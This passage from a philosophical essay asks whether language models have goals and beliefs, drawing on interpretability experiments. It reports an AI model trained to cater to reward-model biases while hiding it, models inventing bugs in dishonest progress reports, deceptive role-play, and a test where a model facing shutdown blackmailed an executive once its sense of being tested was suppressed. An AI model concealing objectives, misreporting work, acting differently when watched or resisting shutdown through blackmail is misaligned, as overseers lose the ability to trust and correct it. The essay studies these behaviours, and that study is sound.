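The same difficulty arises in a case where developers deliberately gave a model a goal. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, had certain fixed biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate in them and answers that recommended bottled water. They also trained the model to cater to these biases and hide that it was doing so. They then tested whether teams of auditors could discover this objective, either from the model's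 behaviour or with access to its internal workings.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to this model at the start of its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring tokens for all three types of prompt they tried. They appeared most often when one of the biases was relevant, as in a request for a banana bread recipe, but also when someone asked for 17 times 23. In a comparison model without the objective, neither word appeared for any prompt.

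Gurnee and colleagues took the words "reward" and "bias" to be signs of a standing representation of the hidden objective. But the model had also learned that reward models are biased, and this belief alone could explain both words. The model might then add chocolate by executing a separate rule that training had installed, "if the user wants a recipe, include chocolate". Removing the directions for "reward" and "bias" would help to decide between these explanations, since a model executing the rule would still add chocolate. Researchers could also tell the model that reward models have a new bias, such as favouring answers that mention tea. The model should start mentioning tea without further training if it has the goal of appeasing reward models, but not if it has only learned a separate rule for each bias.

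The researchers also tried this kind of intervention on a different trait. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state relevant ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, on cases where an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. On a scale from 0 to 1, training lowered the average dishonesty of its progress reports from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore depended on contents that the model represented.

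A second test gave a less clear result. The model played professionals whose instructions included a hidden deceptive aim, and training lowered its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score only to 0.23, even though the same removal raised the untrained model's score to 0.48. Gurnee and colleagues suggest the rest of the improvement depended on other represented contents or on changes their lens did not capture. An executed rule would be one such change. They also warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypassed the representations they can read, so failing to find a goal with the lens would not show the model was safe.

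### Belief without a matching representation

If executing a rule can produce the same behaviour as representing a goal, one may ask why the difference matters to what a model wants. After all, people understood one another's beliefs and desires long before anyone could examine a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that many accounts of belief do not require representations of truth, including accounts in which a person's preferences determine what she believes and wants.

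Chalmers supplies an argument for such a view. He says it is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire anything that someone who wants X will do what she believes will bring X about. Suppose a chatbot found a new way to win each new user's approval, flattering one and criticizing another. It would be odd to deny that it wanted approval just because nobody had found a state that stood for approval. Attributing this desire to it would let us predict what it did next and identify a pattern that a list of its weights would not reveal.

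Interpretationism also has an advantage if theories of representation turn out not to fit neural networks, because it allows us to attribute beliefs to a model without first solving that problem. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, points out that most theories of representation appeal to natural selection and to causal contact with the world, while current systems learn mainly from text and pictures that people have made.

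This view also makes cases of partial belief easier to describe. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A dispositionalist can say that the model has some of the dispositions that go with the belief and lacks others, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". Defenders of the inheritance theory have to say whether the model has the representation, although they could reply that the editing produced a representation that only some processes can use.

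A dispositional view can distinguish between some of the explanations of the flattering chatbot. The chatbots would behave differently with the calm poet and the anxious manager, and only the one with a represented goal would seek approval flexibly enough to count as wanting it. Dispositionalists would disagree with Cummins about a chatbot whose many rules made it behave exactly like the one with a goal in every possible setting. They would say that both want approval, while Cummins would say that only one has the goal and that an engineer who wanted to change their behaviour would need to know which.

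Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for looking inside models is now weaker in one respect. In 2024 they wrote that language models did not plan for the long term and only output probabilities for the next token. Some of the models Gurnee and colleagues examined had been reading email, editing files and working through long programming tasks, which gives an interpreter much more behaviour to interpret.

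However, this behaviour can be misleading. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and it often said that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the model's activations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds. An interpretationist can say that the model was always disposed to attempt blackmail occasionally when it did not think it was being tested, but the researchers had to intervene on its activations to reveal this.

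This counts against interpreting models from their behaviour alone, as Donald Davidson proposed to do with people, but not against the version David Lewis defended in 1974. Lewis's interpreter starts from all the physical facts about someone and works out her beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Applied to a model, this method can use activations and weights as evidence without requiring every belief to have its own representation.

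Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues combines the two kinds of evidence. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and noted which it clearly preferred. They then wrote the beginning of its answer so that it chose the other outcome. In 88 per cent of cases, the model went on to argue for that choice, while the lens showed the word "BUT" much more strongly than when they had written in the preferred option. Reading only the answer would have given the wrong idea of the model's preference. The lens revealed a conflict, but the researchers knew which outcome the model preferred only because they had observed its earlier choices.
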